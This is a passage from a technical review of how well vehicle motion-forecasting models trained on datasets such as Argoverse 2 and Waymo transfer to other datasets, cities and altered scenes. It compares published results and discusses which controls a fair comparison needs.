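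The comparison also includes OptTrajDiff, a larger diffusion model built around QCNet, and FMAE-MA, a multi-agent version of Forecast-MAE. All four models were trained on AV2 and generated 32 futures per scene for 5,000 AV2 scenes and 8,400 WOMD scenes. The distance error in the table is averaged over the scored agents in the best of the 32 futures. Realism is a score from 0 to 1 that Waymo devised for simulated traffic. It rises when the generated futures resemble the recording in speeds, gaps between cars, collisions and departures from the road.

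| Model | Error on AV2 | Error on WOMD | Realism on AV2 | Realism on WOMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptTrajDiff | 0.152 m | 0.310 m | 0.835 | 0.768 |
| Seq-Diffuser | 0.155 m | 0.458 m | 0.787 | 0.688 |
| FMAE-MA | 0.156 m | 0.363 m | 0.796 | 0.709 |
| EP-Diffuser | 0.188 m | 0.348 m | 0.847 | 0.788 |

The diffusion model was more accurate on AV2 without polynomials, but its error nearly tripled on WOMD. The error of the polynomial version, EP-Diffuser, less than doubled, and it overtook both Seq-Diffuser and FMAE-MA. This is stronger evidence for polynomials than the comparison of EP with QCNet, because the two diffusion versions differ in little else. The same pattern held on the 500 hardest scenes from each dataset.

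As in the single-agent test with six modes, the most accurate model on AV2 was also the most accurate on WOMD. EP-Diffuser had the highest realism score on both datasets despite the largest distance error on AV2. But on the hardest AV2 scenes, its agents collided in 12.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% in the recordings. Yao attributes most of the overlaps in the recordings to tracking errors.

### From American streets to German roundabouts

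AV2 and WOMD were both recorded in American cities, so testing a model on another country's roads is a bigger change than moving from AV2 to WOMD. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) introduced software that converts 12 datasets to one format, and used it to run AV2-trained models on rounD, a dataset of drone recordings of German roundabouts. In the scenes they chose, a car is about to enter a roundabout and must go either before or after a car already on it.

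They tested four models in three forms: trained on AV2 alone, trained on AV2 and then briefly on rounD, and trained on rounD alone. The table gives minFDE with six sampled paths, along with each model's result on AV2.

| Model | AV2-trained, on AV2 | AV2-trained, on rounD | Trained on both, on rounD | rounD-trained, on rounD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 1.37 m | 8.07 m | 2.68 m | 2.98 m |
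| ADAPT | 1.45 m | 6.34 m | 3.59 m | 3.62 m |
| FJMP | 1.65 m | 15.07 m | 6.99 m | 5.78 m |
| AutoBot | 2.92 m | 12.46 m | 3.18 m | 3.99 m |

The last column shows that roundabouts are hard even for models trained on them. Training only on AV2 gave errors 1.8 times as high as in that column for ADAPT and 2.6 to 3.1 times as high for the others. The ranking also changed. Wayformer was best on AV2, but ADAPT was best on rounD, and FJMP fell behind AutoBot.

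The change in which model ranks first is not certain. Schumann and colleagues divided AV2 into nine parts and trained each model nine times, leaving out a different part for testing each time. The scores varied enough to change some rankings. Wayformer's lead of 0.08 metres over ADAPT on AV2 could be due to this variation. ADAPT's lead of 1.7 metres on rounD is much larger, but it comes from one trained copy of each model.

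Brief further training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It took a twentieth as many passes through the data as the rounD-only models needed, and Wayformer and AutoBot became more accurate than their rounD-only versions. Training on AV2 evidently helped the models on roundabouts, though it wasn't enough by itself.

The models trained only on AV2 were also surprisingly good at predicting which car would go first. Given one driver who entered the roundabout first and one who waited, they assigned the higher probability of entering to the one who entered in 97% to 98% of pairs. But the probabilities were poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.42 to 0.50. Training on rounD alone didn't fix this for three of the four models, so the change of dataset isn't the main cause of the poor calibration.

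*COTTA* gives a smaller example from South Korea. The published AV2 version of QCNet, run unchanged on Korean vehicles, had a minFDE of 1.46 metres after four seconds. Further training of its decoder, the part that turns an encoded scene into paths, reduced this to 0.44 metres. A QCNet trained only on the Korean data had a higher minFDE than the unchanged model, at 2.72 metres, but a lower minADE (0.54 metres against 0.77). Its final error was about five times its average error, which is unusual, because error that grows with the square of time would give a ratio of only about three. The Korean-only model may have trained badly, so its result is weak evidence that AV2 data are better than local data.

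### One model on 24 datasets

These studies cover only a few pairs of datasets. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, trained a reduced QCNet with 1.35 million parameters separately on each of 24 datasets and tested each version on the other 23, which gave 552 combinations. They scored the first three seconds of each forecast by minADE with six modes.

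WOMD was one of the hardest datasets to forecast without having trained on it. Only models trained on the first Argoverse or on Lyft's dataset came reasonably close to models trained on WOMD. Models trained on AV2 did not, which suggests that the AV2-to-WOMD test is demanding even though the two datasets have similar specifications. Models trained on the first Argoverse may have benefited from the three-second limit, since that dataset was designed for three-second forecasts.

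Westny and colleagues also looked for a way to predict such results before training any forecasting model. They trained a separate network to summarise the agents in each scene as lists of 32 numbers, and used the KL divergence to measure how differently those numbers are distributed in two datasets. Across the 552 combinations, divergence and forecasting error had a rank correlation of 0.81. When the network was trained without WOMD, WOMD's divergence was 70 from the first Argoverse, 86 from Lyft's data and 157 from AV2, which agrees with the forecasting results.

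Choosing the training data with the lowest divergence gave one of the three best available sources for 83% of the datasets, compared with 21% when choosing the largest dataset.

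## Why cross-dataset results depend on direction and preparation

WOMD has more than twice as many training scenes as AV2, so one might expect a model trained on it to lose less accuracy on the other dataset. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) tested this by reversing their earlier experiment, training the same models on the converted WOMD scenes and testing them on AV2.

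All the models trained on WOMD did much worse on AV2 than on WOMD. With one predicted trajectory, EP-Q's average error (minADE) rose by 0.643 metres, or 78%. When EP-Q was trained on AV2 and tested on WOMD, this error fell by 0.022 metres. Yao and colleagues conclude that models trained on WOMD, the larger dataset, were less robust.

EP-Q still had the lowest error of the models on AV2. But training on all agents equally, which had earlier helped both QCNet and EP-Q, this time helped only EP-Q. With six modes, it reduced the increase in EP-Q's minADE from 0.310 to 0.252 metres, while QCNet's increase hardly changed (0.349 and 0.351 metres). The researchers suspect QCNet's performance suffered because they had to restrict its input to fit the model into memory.

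### Comparing both directions on the same scenes

The rise of 0.643 metres is the difference between errors on two different sets of scenes. The table shows all four of EP-Q's one-mode average errors, two of them calculated from the changes that Yao and colleagues report.

| EP-Q trained on | Tested on AV2 | Tested on WOMD |
|---|---|---|
| AV2 | 1.161 m | 1.139 m |
| WOMD | 1.464 m | 0.821 m |

The increase in error from training on the other dataset is almost the same in both directions. Training on WOMD instead of AV2 adds 0.303 metres on AV2 scenes, and training on AV2 instead of WOMD adds 0.318 metres on WOMD scenes.

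The reported changes look so different because EP-Q's error on its own dataset is 0.340 metres higher for AV2 than for WOMD:

WOMD to AV2: 0.340 + 0.303 = 0.643

AV2 to WOMD: −0.340 + 0.318 = −0.022

The same comparison is possible for all four models with six modes. The last column repeats the extra errors on WOMD from the previous section, which come from Yao's dissertation and are based on slightly different WOMD scores.

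| Model | minFDE on AV2, trained on WOMD | minFDE on AV2, trained on AV2 | Extra error on AV2 | Extra error on WOMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 1.212 m | 0.701 m | 73% | 45% |
| Forecast-MAE | 1.369 m | 0.792 m | 73% | 85% |
| EP-F | 1.333 m | 0.865 m | 54% | 68% |
| EP-Q | 1.196 m | 0.922 m | 30% | 43% |

Three of the four models lost less performance when trained on WOMD and tested on AV2 than in the reverse direction. The exception, QCNet, was the only one whose input was restricted during WOMD training. Transfer was still poor, since all four would have done better on AV2 if they had been trained on it. But on this measure, training on the larger dataset did not generally make models less robust.

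### Easier scenes and cleaner labels

Yao and colleagues suggest that their conversion made WOMD too easy by starting the forecast later. A model trained on the easier scenes may not learn enough about difficult behaviour to forecast AV2's scenes.

The researchers showed that the later start makes the motion simpler, but not that this causes the poor transfer. They could test that by training one model with each start time and comparing the two on AV2.

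They also suspect that label noise contributes, because their earlier estimates found less of it in WOMD than in AV2. Suppose a model estimates a car's speed from two positions 0.1 seconds apart. At a distance of 20 metres, WOMD's typical error of 0.04 metres would put the speed off by about 0.4 metres per second and the forecast off by 1.6 metres after 4.1 seconds. With AV2's error of 0.09 metres, the forecast would be off by 3.7 metres. A model trained on AV2 therefore has a reason to average over more of the history, while one trained on WOMD may rely too much on the latest positions.

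This example assumes independent errors, although Argo AI smoothed its tracks. Yao and colleagues have not tested the noise explanation, but they propose experiments with known noise levels, such as adding AV2-like noise to WOMD's training tracks.

### UniTraj's results in both directions

A year earlier, Feng and colleagues had found that WOMD was the best training set for transfer to other datasets. Their UniTraj software converts several datasets to one format. They used it to train MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot on AV2, on WOMD, and on nuScenes, a smaller dataset from the United States and Singapore. The table gives brier-minFDE for vehicles.

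| Trained on | MTR, on AV2 | MTR, on WOMD | Wayformer, on AV2 | Wayformer, on WOMD | AutoBot, on AV2 | AutoBot, on WOMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 4.50 | 7.38 | 4.68 | 7.16 | 4.48 | 6.89 |
| AV2 | 2.08 | 4.68 | 2.38 | 4.80 | 2.51 | 4.43 |
| WOMD | 3.63 | 2.13 | 3.60 | 2.10 | 3.23 | 2.47 |
| All three | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.12 | 2.09 | 2.54 | 2.47 |

On WOMD, MTR scored 4.68 when trained on AV2 and 2.13 when trained on WOMD, a difference of 2.55. On AV2, it scored 3.63 when trained on WOMD and 2.08 when trained on AV2, a difference of 1.55. The other two models show the same pattern. On nuScenes, training on WOMD also gave better results than training on AV2, with MTR scoring 3.10 against 3.72. Training on WOMD was again better for AutoBot's pedestrian forecasts, but by a smaller margin.

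MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot show no common pattern in how well their confidences transferred between datasets, as measured by the average confidence penalty (brier-minFDE minus minFDE). On WOMD, MTR's penalty was 0.35 after training there and 0.64 after training on AV2, so its confidences, like its positions, transferred badly. Wayformer's penalty on AV2 was lower after training on WOMD (0.46) than after training on AV2 (0.63). AutoBot's was about 0.82 in all four combinations of training and test dataset, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving all six modes equal confidence.

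*RetroMotion* added a newer model to the WOMD-to-AV2 test in 2025. Its brier-minFDE of 3.51 was slightly better than MTR's and Wayformer's but worse than AutoBot's 3.23. Its miss rate of 31% was the lowest of the four, compared with 40% for AutoBot.

That miss rate is almost the same as the 30% that Feng and colleagues report for MTR trained on AV2 itself. But RetroMotion, trained on WOMD, had a minFDE of 2.84 metres, compared with 1.68 for MTR. If both models' hits were off by 0.9 metres on average, RetroMotion's misses would be off by an average of 7.2 metres, about twice MTR's 3.5.

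The *RetroMotion* results don't show how much of this error comes from the change of dataset, because they don't include a version trained on AV2. The model also used about 1 second of history, as on WOMD, while the UniTraj models used 2 seconds.

### How the two studies prepared the data

| | Yao and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| History | 5 s | 2 s |
| Forecast scored | 4.1 s | 6 s |
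| Road users | all types | vehicles |
| Scored agents | one per scenario | all those the dataset marks for training |
| Training examples, AV2 | 199,908 | about 180,000 |
| Training examples, WOMD | 472,235 | about 1,800,000 |
| Map | lane centre lines, crossings | also road lines, speed bumps, stop signs |
| Metrics | minADE and minFDE, with one and six modes | mainly brier-minFDE, with six modes |
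| Comparison | same model on its own dataset | models trained on different data, on the same test scenes |

The last row explains much of the disagreement. If both studies' results are compared on the same test scenes, most of the models perform better when trained on WOMD.

The preparation also affects which dataset is harder. Suppose a car in WOMD starts to turn 3 seconds into the scenario and finishes at 6 seconds. With 2 seconds of history, the model has to forecast the whole turn. With 5 seconds, it has observed two thirds of the turn and must forecast only the rest and the drive away.

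Feng and colleagues measure difficulty by the final error of a simple extrapolation. In their version of the datasets, this error was below 10 metres for about 24% of WOMD's vehicles but 46% of AV2's, so WOMD was harder. In Yao and colleagues' version, most errors were lower on WOMD.

The choice of agents may add to this difference. Picking agents at random from WOMD's mixed list may give a sample with more pedestrians and cyclists than AV2's focal agents, which are mostly vehicles. Because pedestrians move slowly, including more of them would lower the average error on WOMD. Feng and colleagues avoid this by using only vehicles.

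One study used ten times as many WOMD examples as AV2 examples, compared with 2.4 times in the other. This could have made its WOMD-trained models more robust. The map features should have had the opposite effect, because a model trained on WOMD may have learned to use speed bumps and stop signs, which AV2's map doesn't include.

The choice of metric can't explain the disagreement. Feng and colleagues also report minFDE, and by that metric MTR's extra error was 127% on WOMD and 87% on AV2. But the studies differ in many other ways, including their models, so the published results can't show how much each difference contributes.

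### A transfer test with twice the forecast length

Wilson and colleagues' test between the first Argoverse and AV2 shows how a change in the task can look like a failure to generalise. They used the WIMP forecasting model with six modes, included only motor vehicles, and worked with a preliminary version of AV2.

| Trained on | Tested on | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Argoverse, 3 s | First Argoverse, 3 s | 1.14 m | 12% |
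| AV2, 6 s | First Argoverse, 3 s | 2.05 m | 27% |
| First Argoverse, 3 s | AV2, 3 s | 1.88 m | 26% |
| First Argoverse, 3 s | AV2, 6 s | 6.82 m | 77% |
| AV2, 6 s | AV2, 6 s | 2.91 m | 43% |

The 2.3-fold gap on AV2's six-second forecasts comes from both the longer forecast and the unfamiliar dataset. For the model trained on the first Argoverse, doubling the forecast length multiplied the error by 3.6.

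Separating the two effects requires the AV2-trained model's error at three seconds, which is not in the results. The model's minADE of 1.48 metres is about half its minFDE, as it would be if the error grew steadily with time. If so, its error at three seconds would be about 1.46 metres, and the model trained on the first Argoverse would have only 1.3 times as much error at that point. The real ratio may be higher, because a different mode could be closest at three seconds.

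The longer forecast also affects which direction looks better. Wilson and colleagues conclude that transfer from AV2 to the first Argoverse is more useful, because the error was only 1.8 times that of a model trained on the first Argoverse. At three seconds, the estimated ratio for the reverse transfer is 1.3, which suggests the opposite. They defend the six-second test on the grounds that sequence models are often trained and tested on different lengths, as in machine translation, but they also list forecast length among the possible causes of the gap.

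The amount of history also changed, from 2 seconds in the first Argoverse to 5 in AV2. The Korean test in *COTTA* has a similar problem. Its scenes have 2 seconds of history and 4 seconds to forecast, so a model trained on AV2 is tested on a new country and a new task at the same time.

### The effect of more data and more varied data

Feng and colleagues checked whether WOMD transferred well just because it was larger. They trained AutoBot on 30,000 random samples from each dataset. WOMD was still the better source, but by less:

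| Extra brier-minFDE from training on the other dataset | All samples | 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on WOMD, tested on AV2 | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Trained on AV2, tested on WOMD | 1.96 | 1.85 |

WOMD's lead over AV2 on nuScenes also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.25. Size therefore seems to explain part of WOMD's advantage. Feng and colleagues attribute the rest to variety, because WOMD has about twice the share of left and right turns and more vehicles that are hard to forecast. That is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by giving both datasets the same mix of turns.

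Combining the datasets helped most where data were scarce. On nuScenes, MTR's brier-minFDE fell from 2.86 to 2.27. It fell from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 for straight driving. On AV2, MTR improved slightly while AutoBot did not. Feng and colleagues think AutoBot, which has 1.5 million parameters compared with MTR's 60 million, is too small to benefit.

Adding 30,000 computer-generated scenes to nuScenes, in contrast, left AutoBot's score almost unchanged (3.55 and 3.56). Trained on those scenes alone, it scored 14.35.

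Training a model on a second dataset can make it worse on the first. When AutoBot was trained on 30,000 WOMD samples and then on AV2, the second stage improved its AV2 result by 0.92 but worsened its WOMD result by 0.52. In the reverse order, its WOMD result improved by 2.06 and its AV2 result worsened by 0.98. A developer who adapts a model to a new city therefore needs to test it again on the old ones.

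Westny and colleagues offer a reason why direction matters. They measure how well one dataset covers another using KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. Suppose speeds in two datasets are normally distributed with the same mean, but the standard deviation is 1 metre per second in the narrow dataset and 3 in the wide one. The divergence is 0.65 when the wide dataset is used to approximate the narrow one, but 2.90 in the reverse direction, because the narrow dataset contains almost none of the wide one's extreme speeds.

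Using a network trained without WOMD, Westny and colleagues measured a divergence of 97 when WOMD stood in for AV2 and 157 when AV2 stood in for WOMD. This agrees with UniTraj's finding that WOMD-trained models lose less performance on AV2 than AV2-trained models lose on WOMD. Westny and colleagues also found that WOMD transfers well to many other datasets. But always choosing the largest dataset as the source gave an average error 243% above that of the best available source, while choosing by divergence gave one 21% above it.

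*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) makes a stronger claim for variety. Its models predict a compressed description of how a scene continues, and their error is called the "surprise score". Training on 63,000 scenes from nuPlan, a dataset for planning research, gave a score of 0.273 on AV2, compared with 0.228 when the same number of scenes came from nuPlan and AV2 together.

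This comparison doesn't isolate geography. About three quarters of the combined pool is AV2 data, so a random sample would contain roughly 48,000 scenes from the same dataset as the test. The study treats nuPlan as one geography, although it covers Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. It also describes AV2 as coming from Miami and Austin, whereas Wilson and colleagues list six cities.

The combined model also did better than one trained on 200,000 AV2 scenes, which had a surprise of 0.264. This would be better evidence for variety, but the 0.264 figure comes from a single training run that became unstable, as Jaiswal acknowledges. Surprise is also measured in each model's own compressed description of the scenes. A model that produced the same description for every scene would have a surprise of zero, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts.

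### Changing only the city

All the comparisons so far are between datasets that differ in labelling as well as streets. Feng and colleagues kept the labelling the same by training AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three nuPlan cities. The table gives the brier-minFDE scores.

| Trained on | Tested on Pittsburgh | Tested on Boston | Tested on Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
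| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Training on another city raised the score (higher is worse) by 23% to 104%, although the data format and the number of samples stayed the same. A change of city alone can therefore make performance substantially worse. The effect also depended on direction. The Boston model scored 1.7 worse than the local model in Pittsburgh, while the Pittsburgh model scored only 0.5 worse than the local model in Boston.

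Feng and colleagues link the Singapore model's poor average to driving on the left. That can't fully explain the differences between cities, because the Boston model's performance dropped more in Pittsburgh than in Singapore. The road layout and the kinds of manoeuvre in each sample may also matter.

### Separating traffic, labels and task

Researchers have mostly studied motion forecasting within single datasets, and Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) warn in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that this can reduce accuracy in unfamiliar settings. Testing on a second dataset checks this better than another score on the first. But a higher error on the second dataset can come from differences in traffic, labels or the forecasting task, and each needs its own control.

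| What may have changed | Control |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the test scenes | Train another copy on the test dataset and compare both on the same scenes |
| Amount of training data | Use the same number of examples from each dataset |
| Forecasting task | Match history and forecast length in training and testing, then repeat with a different start time |
| Scored agents | Match the types and the selection rule, and report each type separately |
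| Map and other inputs | Remove features that only one dataset has, and measure what this costs within each dataset |
| Label noise | Add noise of known size to the cleaner dataset |
| Streets and local behaviour | Hold out a city within one dataset |
| Chance | Repeat the training runs and resample the test scenes |

AV2 and nuPlan both include Pittsburgh, so a researcher could use the city to compare the effects of place and dataset. After training a model on AV2's Pittsburgh scenes, the researcher could test it on AV2's Miami scenes, which use the same labelling system, to see the effect of changing the city. Testing the same model on nuPlan's Pittsburgh scenes would show the effect of changing the dataset.

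Each test would need a second model, trained on the test scenes' own city and dataset, as a baseline. If the AV2 Pittsburgh model's extra error were 0.3 metres in Miami and 0.9 metres on nuPlan's Pittsburgh scenes, the change of dataset would matter more than the change of city. The researcher would still have to match the tasks and the scored agents before attributing the 0.9 metres to the labels.

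## Testing with altered scenes, shifted conditions and imperfect inputs

When Yao and colleagues moved models from AV2 to WOMD, the cities, labelling, map format and choice of scenes all changed at once. To find out which kind of change makes a model perform worse, a developer can instead take scenes from one dataset and alter a single feature, such as the parked cars, the shape of the road or the noise in the observed tracks.

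### Removing road users who shouldn't matter

A car parked on the far side of a junction should not affect a forecast of where the recording car will go. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) deleted such road users from WOMD's validation scenes to test whether the forecasts changed.

Five people watched each 20-second segment and marked every road user who would influence a human driver in the recording car's place. The researchers treated a road user as relevant if at least one of the five had marked it, because deleting a relevant pedestrian would change the correct forecast. On average, 13% of road users in a scene were relevant. The researchers deleted the rest and compared the forecasts for the recording car before and after.

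The average minADE rose by only 2% to 8%, but forecasts for individual scenes changed much more. One model, MultiPath++, became more accurate in 43% of scenes, and these gains offset many of the losses in the average. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also averaged the size of the change, ignoring its direction. If the error rises from 0.4 to 0.6 metres in one scene and falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in another, the average error stays at 0.5 metres, but the average absolute change is 0.2 metres, or 40%. Their headline figure of 25% to 38% is an average of this kind, so it counts gains in accuracy as well as losses.

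| Model | minADE before | minADE after | Average absolute change | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m (27%) | 0.475 | 0.447 |
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m (38%) | 0.554 | 0.524 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m (26%) | 0.546 | 0.539 |

MultiPath++ had the highest mAP on the original scenes and Wayformer had the highest on the altered ones, though both leads were small. The ranking by minADE did not change.

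After the deletions, some forecasts turned right in the middle of a straight road. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the models partly rely on parked cars to locate the road, even though they are also given a map. In a version of MultiPath++ trained to forecast all road users, randomly deleting stationary ones during training lowered the original minADE from 0.90 to 0.82 metres and the average absolute change from 0.23 to 0.18 metres.

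The altered scenes may be unrealistically empty, since a busy street that has lost 87% of its traffic may be unlike anything in the training data. The average absolute change across models was 0.13 metres when the researchers deleted all the irrelevant road users, but 0.05 metres when they deleted only as many as there were relevant ones.

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that some of the deleted road users did matter. Roelofs and colleagues didn't expect the labellers to trace indirect influence. In a queue of five cars, they expected a labeller to mark only the one directly in front of the recording car. But if the other four disappear, that car can drive off and the recording car can follow. The labellers also judged road users one at a time, whereas the test removes them together. If two pedestrians block the road, removing either one leaves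 the car waiting, but removing both lets it go. In such scenes the recorded track is no longer the right answer, and a model that responds sensibly may get a worse score.

Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of pedestrians and found that removing more than two neighbours, each irrelevant on its own, often changed a person's path. The simulated pedestrians follow simple rules, so we can't infer from them how often this happens in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The advantage of simulation is that the scene can be rerun after each deletion to get the correct path. On these scenes, most recent models were already fairly robust to losing irrelevant neighbours, but they handled indirect influence poorly.

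### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, altered the map instead. They added bends to scenes from the first Argoverse, starting 5 metres ahead of the car. Each point on the map moves sideways by an amount that depends on its distance x beyond the start of the bend. In one example, the shift is 0.002x³ metres for the first 10 metres, after which the road continues straight. By then the road is 2 metres to the side of its original path and points 31 degrees away from its original direction. The same rule shifts the positions of other road users, which keeps cars in their lanes.

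A bend is a fair test only if a car could drive round it. The researchers calculated the highest speed at which tyres grip on a curve of radius R as v = √(μgR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ, the friction coefficient, is 0.7. The bend in the example has a smallest radius of about 13 metres, so the limit is about 9.3 metres per second, or 34 km/h. If the recorded car was travelling faster than the limit, they slowed down its past track.

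For each scene, a program then tried a series of bends and kept the one that put the largest share of the model's predicted positions off the road. The table shows how many scenes had at least one off-road position.

| Model | Original scenes | Worst bend found |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% |

The rule-based model's result confirms that the bends are drivable. But 66% is a worst case and doesn't estimate how often LaneGCN would fail on real roads. With the gentlest bends, LaneGCN's rate was 8%.

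To check that such roads exist, Bahari and colleagues took 20,000 random map squares from each of four places, including Paris and Hong Kong, and searched them for layouts similar to their altered scenes. Some of LaneGCN's predicted paths left the road in these real places too. This shows that the failures can happen on real roads, but not how common they are, because the researchers looked for roads that resembled known failures.

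The altered scenes are less realistic in how the car approaches the bend. Most people corner more gently than the friction limit allows, and a real driver would usually slow down before the bend. The past track in an altered scene often doesn't show this slowing. Bahari and colleagues think the models failed because this clue was missing, since in most training scenes the past track alone shows where the car is going. The test detects a model that makes too little use of the map, but it probably makes bends harder to forecast than they are in real traffic.

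Further training on altered scenes reduced LaneGCN's rate from 66% to 46%. Its average and final errors on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 and 2.98 metres, so the safer version would have scored the same as the old one on a leaderboard based on those errors.

*A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) repeats the test on AV2 but averages over different bends instead of choosing the worst. On the altered scenes, a measure of off-road driving rose from 0.30 to 1.19 for AutoBot and from 0.68 to 4.16 for Wayformer, although Wayformer had been slightly more accurate on AV2 in the UniTraj comparison. Adding a training penalty for leaving the road lowered Wayformer's 4.16 to 1.69.

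### Changing the place and the weather

A bent road is still artificial. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, used real recordings by the self-driving cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company. Models train on 388,406 scenes from Moscow in dry weather and forecast vehicles five seconds ahead. The evaluation data contain 26,865 more dry Moscow scenes and 9,939 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some with rain, sleet or snow. (The competition page by Yandex Research lists Innopolis, a Russian town, in place of Tel Aviv.)

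The competition score combines error with uncertainty. A program replaces the forecasts with the true tracks one by one, starting with the most uncertain, as if the car were handing its hardest cases to a person. The score is the area under the curve of the remaining average error, plotted against the fraction of forecasts replaced. Suppose four forecasts have errors of 8, 2, 1 and 1. If the model's uncertainty ranks them correctly from worst to best, the average error falls from 3 to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the area is 0.81. The same forecasts ranked in the opposite order give an area of 2.19.

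Malinin and colleagues tested two kinds of model, BC and DIM, in groups of five. The likelihood error and the competition score in the table cover familiar and shifted scenes together, and lower values are better on both measures.

| Model | minFDE, dry Moscow | minFDE, shifted scenes | Likelihood error | Competition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1.64 m | 2.28 m | 65.2 | 10.6 |
| DIM | 1.49 m | 2.00 m | 56.7 | 15.2 |

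DIM's forecasts were better by distance and by likelihood, but BC's uncertainty identified its bad forecasts more reliably, so BC had the better competition score. Neither model could recognise unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers used uncertainty to separate shifted scenes from Moscow scenes, they scored between 51% and 53%, where guessing scores 50%. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses the same data to test a detection method based on the model's gradients, the quantities used to adjust it during training.

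Place and weather change together in the standard division, so the 34% to 39% rise in minFDE can't be attributed to either one alone. Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor may also be harder to forecast even for a model trained there, but no such model provides a comparison. A researcher could easily test the effect of weather separately by comparing wet and dry scenes from Moscow. By the dataset's own counts, the evaluation data include about 3,700 Moscow scenes with rain, sleet or snow that the standard division leaves out.

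### Holding out the dangerous scenes

*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) created a shift within WOMD by dividing its scenes by danger. Its program scores sharp manoeuvres, short gaps and short times to collision. Recorded tracks can hide danger, because a driver who brakes early for a cyclist never gets close, so the program also calculates what would have happened if each road user had continued along the lane at the same speed.

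The researchers held out the highest-scoring 20% of about 170,000 scenarios and trained on the rest. They tested MTR, which led WOMD's leaderboard at the time, and a simpler model called A-VRNN. The collision rate is the average number of recorded road users that a predicted path runs into.

| | minFDE, ordinary scenes | minFDE, dangerous scenes | Collision rate, ordinary | Collision rate, dangerous |
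|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 1.59 m | 1.59 m | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| A-VRNN | 5.26 m | 5.55 m | 0.042 | 0.099 |
| Recorded tracks | | | 0.005 | 0.017 |

MTR's final error was less than a third of A-VRNN's, but its forecasts caused as many collisions. A developer who looked only at minFDE would also have concluded that MTR did as well in dangerous scenes as in ordinary ones.

The main weakness is that the test scenes are more prone to collisions regardless of the model. Even the recorded tracks overlap more than three times as often in these scenes as in ordinary ones, partly because the program counts overlaps when it scores danger. MTR's overlap rate exceeds the recorded rate by 0.039 in ordinary scenes and 0.083 in dangerous ones, so the gap still more than doubles. To show that unfamiliarity causes this increase, the researchers would also need to test a model trained on similar dangerous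 scenes.

Stoler and colleagues then trained MTR with more weight on dangerous scenes and a reward for assigning confidence to collision-free paths. Its collision rate fell from 0.100 to 0.086. But its minFDE rose to 1.91 metres and its mAP fell from 0.30 to 0.22, so a team trying to win Waymo's competition would have had no reason to make that change.

### Comparing several shifts on the same dataset

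*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach with three divisions of about 45,000 WOMD scenarios. The first holds out the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, using Roelofs and colleagues' labels, and deletes those road users from the test scenes. The second holds out the scenes most dangerous to the recording car. The third groups road layouts by the shape of their lane network and holds out the most distinct groups. A random division serves as the reference.

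The table gives minFDE on each test set. The last model receives only the recording car's past track, without a map or neighbours.

| Model | Random | Crowded, then emptied | Dangerous | New road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.33 m | 2.94 m | 2.36 m | 2.93 m |
| AutoBot | 2.50 m | 3.34 m | 3.35 m | 3.46 m |
| MTR, reduced | 3.32 m | 3.93 m | 3.52 m | 3.49 m |
| SceneTransformer | 4.33 m | 5.45 m | 4.14 m | 4.56 m |
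| Past track only | 10.69 m | 12.76 m | 11.29 m | 7.68 m |

The models rank in the same order in every column, so the one with the lowest distance error on the random test was also the best under each shift. It is still unclear whether leaderboard winners would stay ahead, because the researchers had to cut MTR from 60 million parameters to 27 million and trained each model only once per division.

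Navarro and colleagues also scored stability by comparing each model with a copy of itself trained on the random split. The stability ranking was almost the reverse of the quality ranking. The model given only the past track was the most stable because it had little accuracy to lose. Stability is therefore a poor reason to choose a model unless its error is also low.

The road-layout test gives the clearest evidence of a failure to generalise. Most of the held-out roads are simple, straight corridors, and the model without a map did 5% better there than on its validation scenes, while the other four models did 8% to 37% worse. Harder scenes can't easily explain that difference, though the model without a map also lacks information about neighbouring road users. The crowded-scene test is harder to interpret because it changes both the kind of street and the number of road users left on it.

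AutoBot had the lowest collision rate in dangerous scenes, 0.032 compared with 0.066 to 0.078 for the three larger models. But its average error in those scenes, 3.58 metres, was larger than its final error, which is unusual because errors normally grow with time. Someone should look at its predicted paths before concluding that they are safer.

### Noisy positions and missed road users

Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that benchmarks usually assume the software supplying the tracks makes no errors. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) measures how these errors affect AV2 models.

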